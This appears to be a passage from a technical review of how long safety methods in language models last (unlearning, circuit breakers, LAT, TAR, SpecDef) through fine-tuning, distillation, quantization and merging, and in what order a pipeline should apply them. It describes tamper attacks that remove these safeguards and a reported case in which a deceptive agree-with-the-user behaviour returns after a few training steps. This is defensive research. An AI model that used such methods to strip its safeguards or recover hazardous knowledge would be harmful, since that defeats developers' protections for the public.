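Adding harmful prompts to the distillation data can make the student easier to jailbreak, even though it is the obvious way to carry a circuit breaker across. This happened in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), which trained students on a teacher's safe responses to jailbreak prompts in several languages. The paper attributes the result to borderline examples in the data, weaknesses inherited from the teacher, and forgetting of earlier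 training. Removing the borderline examples reduced or reversed the damage, leaving two models harder to jailbreak than before. If the teacher were circuit-broken, a student trained on its meaningless replies might also learn to write nonsense without acquiring the internal change that produced it.

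## Can these methods be built to last?

These methods can be built to last to some extent. ILU, an addition to RMU, kept about 90% of its effect through ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks. There is no good evidence yet that any design withstands someone determined to remove the safeguard.

A safeguard is durable if it survives the developer's own later training and deployment, and tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. A method can meet one standard without meeting the other. Researchers built most of the longer-lasting designs for open-weight models, so they have mostly tested them with deliberate attacks. A company that keeps its weights private mainly needs durability.

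### Training against future changes

One way to make a safeguard last is to evaluate its loss at θ + Δ instead of only at the current weights θ, where Δ is a change that later training might make. TAR and sharpness-aware unlearning both do this, but they choose Δ differently.

TAR finds Δ by simulating an attack. For each update, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for K steps on data that would undo the safeguard. The developer then measures how safely the damaged copy behaves, works out which weight changes would make it safer, applies those changes to the original model and discards the copy. With θ_K for the copy's weights, the objective is

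L_safe(θ_K) + λ·L_retain(θ)

where L_safe is low when the model still behaves safely. An exact gradient would have to track how all K steps depend on θ. TAR ignores that dependence, but every update still costs K extra training steps. The objective also covers only attacks like the simulated ones.

Sharpness-aware unlearning skips the simulation and prepares for the worst small change in any direction:

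min over θ of [ max over δ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + γ·L_retain(θ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The method approximates the inner maximum with one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. LAT has the same structure but perturbs activations instead of weights. If the method works, the model ends up in a flat region where small weight changes in any direction keep the forget loss low, which might also help the unlearning survive rounding of the weights.

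RepNoise works on activations. Its loss has three parts: one preserves behaviour on harmless text, one makes harmful text harder for the model to predict, and one pulls the activations on harmful text towards random noise. The aim is to leave little information about harmful text for later fine-tuning to build on. Results so far have been poor, and Feng and colleagues found that RepNoise failed quickly under RL.

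### Preparing for ordinary fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, set out to make unlearning durable. Their method, ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

L_unlearn(θ) + λ·[ d/dw L_task(w·f_θ) at w = 1 ]²

Here f_θ is the model's output, w is a single number that multiplies it, and L_task is the loss on some ordinary fine-tuning dataset. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce that loss. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, a technique for training models whose predictions stay accurate across datasets.

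A single number is a weak check on how fine-tuning will change billions of weights. A model can pass this check and still have much to learn from the dataset, and the ILU models did learn their new tasks. Measurements of the weights are a better clue to why ILU helps. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), fine-tuning partly reversed the changes unlearning had made to the weights, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two movements. With ILU added, the cosine was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at a right angle to the unlearning.

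The main test used Zephyr-7B, which scores 64% on WMDP biology before unlearning. Wang and colleagues applied RMU with and without ILU, then fine-tuned each model on one of six datasets until its accuracy levelled off. One version of ILU used only GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for its penalty, and another used GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande together. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy, with the surviving share in brackets.

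| Fine-tuning data | RMU | RMU with ILU (GSM8K) | RMU with ILU (three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 32% | 33% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 59% (16%) | 36% (88%) | 37% (87%) |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58% (19%) | 33% (97%) | 37% (87%) |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 58% (19%) | 33% (97%) | 38% (84%) |
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 58% (19%) | 38% (81%) | 35% (94%) |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 59% (16%) | 35% (91%) | 34% (97%) |
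| QQP (paraphrase detection) | 59% (16%) | 34% (94%) | 36% (90%) |

Using only mathematics problems in ILU protected the model when it was later trained on five tasks not used in ILU, and adding two more datasets brought no clear benefit. The ILU models learned the new tasks about as well as the untreated model, averaging 82.3% against 82.5%, so the protection doesn't seem to come from making the model harder to train.

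The fine-tuned scores are averages of measurements taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and at the end, so the scores at the end may be somewhat worse. The penalty strength λ also has to be chosen carefully, because 0.05 gave little protection in one test and values above 0.1 could weaken the unlearning itself.

Plain RMU did far worse here than in Shang and colleagues' test, where fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics raised the biology score of the same base model by only eight points. This may be because Wang and colleagues weighted the retain loss at no more than 10, whereas Li and colleagues used 1,200 when they introduced RMU. The lower weight could leave more damage for fine-tuning to repair, although the model's MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. Whatever the cause, RMU's durability evidently depends on tuning details that a developer could easily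 overlook.

A second comparison used NPO instead of RMU, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 72% on WMDP biology before unlearning. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over the same six tasks.

| Method | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Surviving share | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 73% | 15 minutes |
| NPO with LAT | 28% | 36% | 82% | 21 minutes |
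| NPO with ILU | 27% | 30% | 93% | 2 hours |
| TAR | 28% | 30% | 95% | 124 hours |

This is some of the best evidence that LAT helps unlearning last through ordinary training, though the gain is modest. ILU did about as well as TAR in a sixtieth of the time.

ILU was weaker against a deliberate attack. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the Zephyr models on 60 forget-set examples, RMU alone lost all of its effect, RMU with ILU kept 56%, and RMU with sharpness-aware training kept 80%. Sharpness-aware training may therefore be better for tamper resistance, but they didn't test it on the six ordinary tasks.

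Wang and colleagues suggest extending the invariance penalty to other kinds of safety training, but no one appears to have tried it with circuit breakers. A simple first trial would be to add it to the rerouting loss and repeat the WikiText test from *Deep Ignorance*.

### Choosing directions that relearning rarely restores

A model's activations on the forget set vary much more along some directions than along others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* ranks these directions by variance and finds that unlearning mostly changes activations along the few with the highest variance. Relearning then often reverses more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less along the low-variance ones.

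A simplified model of training gives a reason. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that has come back along direction k is roughly

1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) tries to make its changes in activation directions where relearning is slow. Before training, the developer finds the mean activation on the forget set and the directions of highest variance. During training, the developer uses a projection P to remove those components from each activation before computing the loss. For example, RMU's forget loss becomes the average of ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖².

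The tests on Llama-3.1-8B combined MCU with other methods. CIR removes dominant components from each weight update. MLP Breaking resembles circuit breakers because it pushes the outputs of MLP blocks towards a right angle with their original values. The attack fine-tuned each model on 80% of the forget-set facts, and the table gives accuracy on the other 20%. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on those held-out facts and 65.1% on MMLU.

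| Method | Biology before relearning | After relearning | Surviving share | MMLU before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 38% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 43% | 46.5% |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 45% | 63.7% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 77% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 82% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 91% | 64.5% |

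MCU helps little on its own but much more when added to CIR. Most of the improvement in general ability also comes from CIR. The choice of directions to remove seems to matter. In a similar test on cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the top 32 components were removed, compared with 37.6% for 32 random directions. But removing only two components left the biology score at 36.7% after relearning, which was worse than using no MCU. In the same experiments, sharpness-aware training gave small and inconsistent benefits.

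These results are promising for tamper resistance, but they don't settle whether the protection lasts. The paper doesn't test fine-tuning on ordinary downstream tasks, and its theory assumes that the new training data share their dominant directions with the forget set. That assumption is reasonable for relearning on biology, but less so for mathematics problems or customer-service chats.

### TamperBench

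TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tests refusal of harmful requests and not loss of knowledge. Its harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, comes from a language model that judges whether a reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

so a vague, unconvincing answer scores close to 0 and a detailed, persuasive one close to 1.

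For each of the 21 models and each type of fine-tuning, the team ran 40 trials with different learning rates, lengths and prompt formats. They discarded trials that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, and reported the most harmful remaining trial. Every model still scored above 0.74 in its most harmful reported trial.

After malicious fine-tuning, the published circuit-breaker and LAT versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused 10% of harmful requests. TAR refused 38%, and its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before tampering, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 0.45. TAR lost some of those points by ignoring the requested answer format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 0.24. The TAR model that Wang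 and colleagues trained lost less than four points on MMLU, so the damage may depend on how a developer tunes the method.

For the benign tests, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. Afterwards, a contrastive variant of circuit breakers, which also trains the model to group together its activations on harmful prompts, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both scored 0.85. The researchers describe only this variant and TAR as partial improvements, which is discouraging for standard circuit breakers and LAT.

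Even the benign scores are close to worst cases, because the search selected the settings that did the most harm. A developer would choose settings that perform well on the new task, and might never use any close to the harmful ones. But the developer would have to test for the harm to know, because the harmful settings left general ability almost intact.

### The limits of slowing relearning

Many of these designs aim to make relearning take longer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask how far that can go. They start from a standard result on how many steps gradient descent may need to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than ε:

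(L·‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ* is the weights the attacker wants to reach, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. A defender could try to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is also impractical, because such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase the curvature, because training has to use a small learning rate to remain stable where the loss curves sharply.

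Curvature can rise without any change in behaviour. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Making w₁ a thousand times larger and w₂ a thousand times smaller leaves the output the same. But a given change to w₂ now has a thousand times the effect on the output, and for a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to w₂ is a million times greater. The largest stable learning rate for w₂ therefore falls by a factor of a million.

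Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does something similar to a few layers of a language model. It makes those layers stretch certain directions much more and inserts new layers that cancel the effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, general ability hardly changed, and at high enough settings training diverged in every attempt to make the model relearn hazardous biology.

SpecDef blocks all further training, including benign training, so a developer could add it only after the last training stage. Quantization breaks a treated model because rounding can't represent the extreme range of values, so the developer would have to serve the model at full precision.

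It also doesn't stop an informed attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who makes the network about k times deeper can reduce the largest inflated value from M to the k-th root of M. With k = 3, a value of a million falls to 100. In a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest protection they tested took about ten times as many parameters. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

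The proof covers methods that work only by slowing training through curvature, under fairly standard assumptions about the network. It doesn't apply to a method that truly removes knowledge, because the attacker would have to supply that knowledge again.

Rosati and colleagues also compared earlier methods by fine-tuning on hazardous biology until accuracy passed 60% or the run reached its limit of about 510 steps. The table shows two of their five learning rates.

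| Model | WMDP biology before | At the end, lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60%, ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48% | 61% | 20 |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 60% | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% | 30 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% | 40 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 28% | 46% | 43 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% | 66 |

At the higher rate, circuit breakers added about three steps to an attack and TAR added about 46. RepNoise did no better than RMU, which is notable because Rosati also led the work that introduced RepNoise. But at the lowest rate, TAR lost almost none of its effect and several other methods kept a useful part of theirs. A final stage at a low rate might therefore preserve a safeguard that a higher rate would destroy, even when the data are unfavourable.

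### Does failing an attack mean failing in a pipeline?

It may not always be possible to make these methods last. The clearest example is *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, in which Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. Their models answered questions correctly when asked neutrally, but agreed with a user's false claim when the system prompt told them to please the user. The basic method trains the model to answer with that system prompt as it would without it.

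In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, this cut the share of questions on which the model asserted the false claim from 71.1% to 1.1%. Another 100 steps of training on the model's own honest answers to related questions raised it only to 2.2%, so 98% of the reduction survived. Ten steps of training on examples of the deceptive behaviour raised it to 65.2%, so only 8% survived. In these tests, the model was therefore durable under further honest training but had almost no tamper resistance.

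Adding a TAR-style simulation of the attack held the rate to 4.0% after ten deceptive examples, but the protection failed by 25 examples. It also failed when the attacker trained at three times the simulated learning rate. The hardened model followed harmless system instructions only 70.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the original. Most of that loss came from the basic method, which teaches the model to ignore its context, but the hardening added slightly to it.

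Similarly, TamperBench's strongest attacks defeated Booster, a defence that trains the model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. But in a weaker test with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. The weaker test is closer to what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on imperfectly filtered data.

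So a developer shouldn't reject a safeguard for its own pipeline just because an attacker can remove it. A quick failure under attack does show that the capability is still in the weights or very easy to rebuild. The safeguard's durability then depends on later training data not pushing the model back towards that capability. Tang and Khanna's ordinary training was about as favourable as possible, since it used honest answers the model had written itself. Similarly, none of the six tasks in the ILU experiments trains the model on biology.

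A production fine-tuning set is much broader. If it includes harmless biology papers, like those that undid the unlearning in Che and colleagues' tests, it may affect an unlearned model much as an attack would. Testing ILU on such papers would show far more about its value in a real pipeline than testing it again on film reviews.

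## In what order should the steps of a pipeline come?

A company that controls its whole pipeline should usually apply a representation-level method after the last training stage and before quantization, then test the exact model it serves. If the pipeline includes distillation or merging, the company may have to apply the method twice. More durable designs may eventually make the order matter less, but no one seems to have tested one in a full production pipeline.

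### Unlearning and compression in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested order directly by making the same changes to a model in different sequences. The experiments covered 417 combinations of knowledge editing (overwriting individual facts), unlearning, and compression by pruning or quantization. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B, and the unlearning target was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material.

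They defined two measures. If κ(A→B) is a success score between 0 and 1 after change A and then change B,

order-free error = 1 − max( κ(A→B), κ(B→A) )

order sensitivity = | κ(A→B) − κ(B→A) |

Order-free error is the gap between the better order's score and a perfect score. Order sensitivity is how much a developer loses by picking the worse order. The published formula for order-free error takes a minimum instead of the maximum used here, but the paper's text and tables use the better order. For WMDP, where low accuracy means success, the reported order-free error is the lower of the two accuracies.

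The table shows RMU combined with two common 4-bit quantizers. Each cell gives WMDP accuracy, then MMLU accuracy. At 16 bits, the model scored 58% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU before RMU, and 29% and 57% after.

| Quantizer | Quantized only | RMU, then quantized | Quantized, then RMU | Order sensitivity on WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 56%, 60% | 27%, 53% | 45%, 58% | 0.18 |
| AWQ | 57%, 60% | 29%, 56% | 27%, 55% | 0.01 |

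RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 29 points when applied before GPTQ, but by only 11 when applied after it. Repeat unlearning runs varied by about half a point, so chance can't explain the difference. The order hardly mattered with AWQ, or with GPTQ at 8 bits.

"Quantized, then RMU" involves two rounds of quantization, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to decompress the model to train it and then compress it again. That may be why GPTQ did badly. After the first round, every weight is on a grid point, so a second round on the same grid undoes any change from RMU smaller than half a step. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them, so its second grid may not match its first. This explanation is a guess that the paper doesn't test.

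A developer who looked only at MMLU would have chosen the wrong order for GPTQ, because the model that kept most of its hazardous knowledge scored five points higher. With other combinations, the effect of order did not show up in general benchmarks at all. When the team edited facts with MEMIT and pruned the model with Wanda, MMLU was almost identical in both orders, but the success rate of the edits differed by 24 points.

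Unlearning also worked better before pruning than after it. When Wanda removed 45% of the weights, WMDP accuracy was 29% if RMU came first and 39% if it came second. At 55%, RMU after pruning had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 36%. At 25%, the order changed accuracy by about three points.

Gradient difference, an unlearning method that trains on outputs, is an exception. Quantizing with GPTQ first left WMDP accuracy at 27% and MMLU at 56%, while unlearning first gave 24% and 32%, which is close to a broken model. This may be the result of a bad training run, because the model's MMLU score fell from 52% to 35% even with 8-bit GPTQ, which barely affected the other models.

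In an appendix on applying three changes in a row, Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing early, then unlearning, then editing. This contradicts their main advice, which their WMDP scores support. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, WMDP accuracy (lower is better) averaged 26.7% across sequences with RMU before pruning and 31.0% across those with RMU after it. On the base model, the averages were 28.1% and 29.9%. Compressing early seems to help the edits more than the unlearning.

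### The constraints one by one

The best-supported rule is to apply the safeguard after the last stage that trains the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breakers lost their effect after fine-tuning on WikiText. Plain RMU kept from 16% to 92% of its effect through ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the data and how the team had tuned RMU. The evidence for RL is weaker because it comes from RepNoise and from RL that rewarded harmful answers. Small losses also accumulate, so a safeguard that kept 80% of its effect through each of four later steps would finish with 41% if the losses were independent.

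*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, recommends a different order for agents that act on a user's behalf: SFT, then preference training that includes safety, then RL. It argues that unless safe behaviour is already in place, RL will remove a guardrail if doing so gains a few points of task completion. That argument is sensible for ordinary safety preferences, but a developer can still teach safe behaviour before RL and add a circuit breaker afterwards.

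Unlearning should come before quantization, at least for RMU with GPTQ. Even in this order, the unlearning may not survive, because rounding to 4 bits can undo it by itself. The results with AWQ give little reason to prefer either order. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders for circuit breakers or LAT.

If the aim is to remove knowledge, unlearning should also come before distillation. Lee and colleagues' results with distillation and UNDO support this, but the strongest results come from models with at most 300 million parameters. A student model that starts from pretrained weights may already have the knowledge.

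A developer who wants the student model to resist adversarial prompts should apply the method again after distillation, because a circuit breaker probably won't transfer to the student through the teacher's written answers. Published pipelines show how easily developers can omit this step. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 went through an RL stage with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, but there is no record of safety-specific training for the smaller models distilled from it. Qwen3-8B was also trained without the RL stages that its teacher went through.

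Merging can also weaken a safeguard, by an amount that is hard to predict. Applying the safeguard after the final merge avoids this problem.

In the table, "measured" means someone has tested the method itself. "Inferred" means results for related methods agree. "Untested" means there is only an argument, or results for related methods disagree.

| Constraint | Unlearning | Circuit breakers | LAT |
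|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Measured, results vary widely | Measured | Measured only alongside other methods |
| After preference training and RL | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Before quantization | Measured for RMU, depends on the quantizer | Untested | Untested |
| Before distillation, to remove knowledge | Measured, mainly in small models | Not applicable | Not applicable |
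| Again after distillation, to resist adversarial prompts | Untested | Inferred | Untested |
| Again after merging | Measured in part | Inferred | Inferred |

### A worked pipeline

Suppose a company fine-tunes a large model, improves its reasoning with RL, distils it into a student with 8 billion parameters, and serves the student quantized to 4 bits. The company wants the student to lack hazardous biology knowledge and to resist jailbreaks.

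Ordinary refusal examples belong in the fine-tuning stage, but RMU and circuit breakers don't, because RL and distillation would still follow. After RL, the company has to decide whether to apply unlearning to the large model before distilling it. Unlearning keeps the student model from learning hazardous biology from the large model's outputs, but it may also damage the reasoning that RL improved, and the student would copy that damage.

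Two constraints conflict when a company distills a model. To remove knowledge, it should treat the teacher before distillation. To make the treatment last, it should treat a model after its last training stage, and distillation is itself a training stage. The best order depends mostly on the student's starting weights. If they are random, unlearning the teacher is worthwhile, and the student then needs only circuit breakers. If they come from ordinary pretraining, unlearning the teacher adds little, and the company would do better to apply both RMU and circuit breakers to the student.

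RMU and circuit breakers also train the weights, so whichever is applied second could weaken the first. Training on both sets of losses together would avoid having to choose an order, though this too needs testing.

Repeating a treatment takes little computing time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues searched a grid of 50 RMU settings for Llama-3-8B. If each run took 20 minutes, as circuit breaker training did for Zou and colleagues, the search would take about 17 hours on one GPU. But most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model, and the team found none that worked for Yi-1.5-9B, so treating the student would require a separate search.

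The loss of ability may be more serious. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by five points. In a bad case, the student would inherit a loss of that size from an unlearned teacher and lose as much again when it is treated itself.

The last step is quantization. If the company rounds the finished weights, it can apply the safeguard to the student first, make a 4-bit version with each candidate quantizer, and keep one in which the safeguard still works. If it instead simulates 4-bit rounding during training, as DeepSeek did, the constraints conflict again, because quantization is part of the last training stage. The natural solution is to add the safeguard's losses to that stage, so that the model learns the safe behaviour with rounded weights. One unlearning method does this on a small scale, but the approach would still need testing with circuit breakers.

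### The case against always going last

If the treatment comes last, no later stage repairs the damage it does to abilities the model has already learned. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes severe capability loss as typical of safety training by SFT, and notes that a preference-based alternative needs a lot of general data to prevent forgetting. The retain loss in circuit breakers and RMU may do little to protect a skill the model has just learned through RL, such as using a new tool, unless the retain set covers that skill.

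Applying the treatment last also means repeating it, the search for settings and the tests for every release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5, and a company working at that pace would have to do all of this several times a year.

A small patch may not require repeating the safety treatment. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited 50 facts at a time into a model that had gone through RMU, its WMDP accuracy stayed between 29% and 32%, depending on the editing method. But in a model unlearned with gradient difference, editing with a low-rank adapter raised accuracy from 26% to 54%, which undid nearly all the unlearning even though the edits had nothing to do with weapons. A developer should therefore rerun the safety tests after even a minor patch, and repeat the treatment only if the model fails them.

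Adding the safeguard last also limits the time for testing it, since all the testing has to fit between that step and the release. Automated jailbreak tests may fit easily, but expert testers need time to find weaknesses, and fixing those weaknesses changes the model again.

### Mixing safety in later, or starting earlier

A developer can keep training for safety instead of adding a safeguard once. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) found that safety tended to degrade when training continued on complex tasks. Its RL therefore has two stages. The first trains general ability, and the second trains safety, values and general ability together under a mixed reward. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a model with safety objectives in both its SFT and RL stages. Such joint training avoids a separate final step that could damage other abilities, and it gives testers earlier versions to work on.

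Both projects train on outputs. Doing the same with a circuit breaker would mean adding its losses to some of the updates in every later stage. The retain loss needs a recent frozen copy of the model as its reference, but the rerouting loss needs an untreated one. With a circuit-broken reference, the rerouting loss would push activations away from their rerouted direction, possibly back towards the original one. A developer would probably need two reference copies, which takes more memory. The same applies when repeating a treatment that has only partly worn off.

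Developers can avoid having to decide when to remove hazardous knowledge by filtering it out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering individual tokens, on the grounds that current unlearning fails after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning and that models aren't organised in a way that makes it easy to remove a capability afterwards. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to screen out hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, for its open-weight model, according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025).

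Filtering requires a developer to choose what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and to pretrain again if that choice changes. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM that avoids this by routing knowledge of each dual-use subject into its own removable module during pretraining. The test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data, both at removing the ability and at resisting relearning, and did not lower general performance. One training run could then supply a version with virology for vetted laboratories and a version without it for everyone else.

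A model can also learn safe behaviour during pretraining, but this may reduce its general ability. Shang and colleagues found that a small safety-pretrained teacher averaged 27.4% on general tests, while a student that learned safety from it by distillation averaged 48.2%. A developer could therefore pretrain one small model for safety and use it to teach more capable ones, including models from another family.

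Filtering doesn't cover hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt, so a late circuit breaker would still be useful.

### Disclosed use in released models

It is hard to find public statements that a major developer used circuit breakers, LAT or unlearning in a production model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes data filtering and post-training towards the values in the company's constitution, but its account of training mentions none of the three methods. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt about the safety policy, and input filters.

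A company that doesn't mention these methods may still use them. Developers publish few details of their training, and a researcher who spoke to Fortune about pretraining filters called the large AI companies "incredibly secretive".

The clearest example of a released model that uses these methods is Cygnet, a demonstration model built on Llama-3-8B by Gray Swan, a security company where some of the researchers behind circuit breakers worked. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* mentions only "state-of-the-art techniques", but Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet as combining circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Researchers have also published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with circuit breakers or LAT. They added these safeguards after Meta had finished its post-training, which is the order the evidence favours.

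The nearest measure in a major commercial model acted while the model was running. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, which said that Anthropic would limit the model's help with building frontier AI systems through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations as it generates text. A measure applied while the model is running doesn't have to survive any training, but early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Within two days of the release, Anthropic had replaced the measure with a classifier that passes such requests to a less capable model.

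### Testing the served model

Developers often evaluate several checkpoints during training, and a safeguard that works in one may fail in the next. Anthropic states that the evaluations in its Fable 5.1 card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, but the exceptions can be important. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards around them. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming and human trials on chemical and biological weapons with an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which had no harmlessness safeguards. It didn't directly compare that version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

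That choice was reasonable for finding out what the model could do without restrictions. The trials were also hard to repeat at short notice, since one involved five teams of three people and another involved ten chemists with PhDs. But a test on an earlier checkpoint can't show whether a circuit breaker or RMU still works after the remaining steps. To find that out, the developer has to test the final weights at the precision it will serve them in.

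It should also test them with the outer defences both on and off. Testing with the defences on shows what users will experience. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But if a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the test won't reveal that a circuit breaker has stopped working. Turning off the filter and the system prompt shows whether the safeguard in the weights still has any effect.

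A family like K2-Horizon has too many quantized builds for a company to give them all the same attention. Automated jailbreak and WMDP tests could cover every build, and expert testers could focus on the most-used builds and any whose automated scores differ from the rest.
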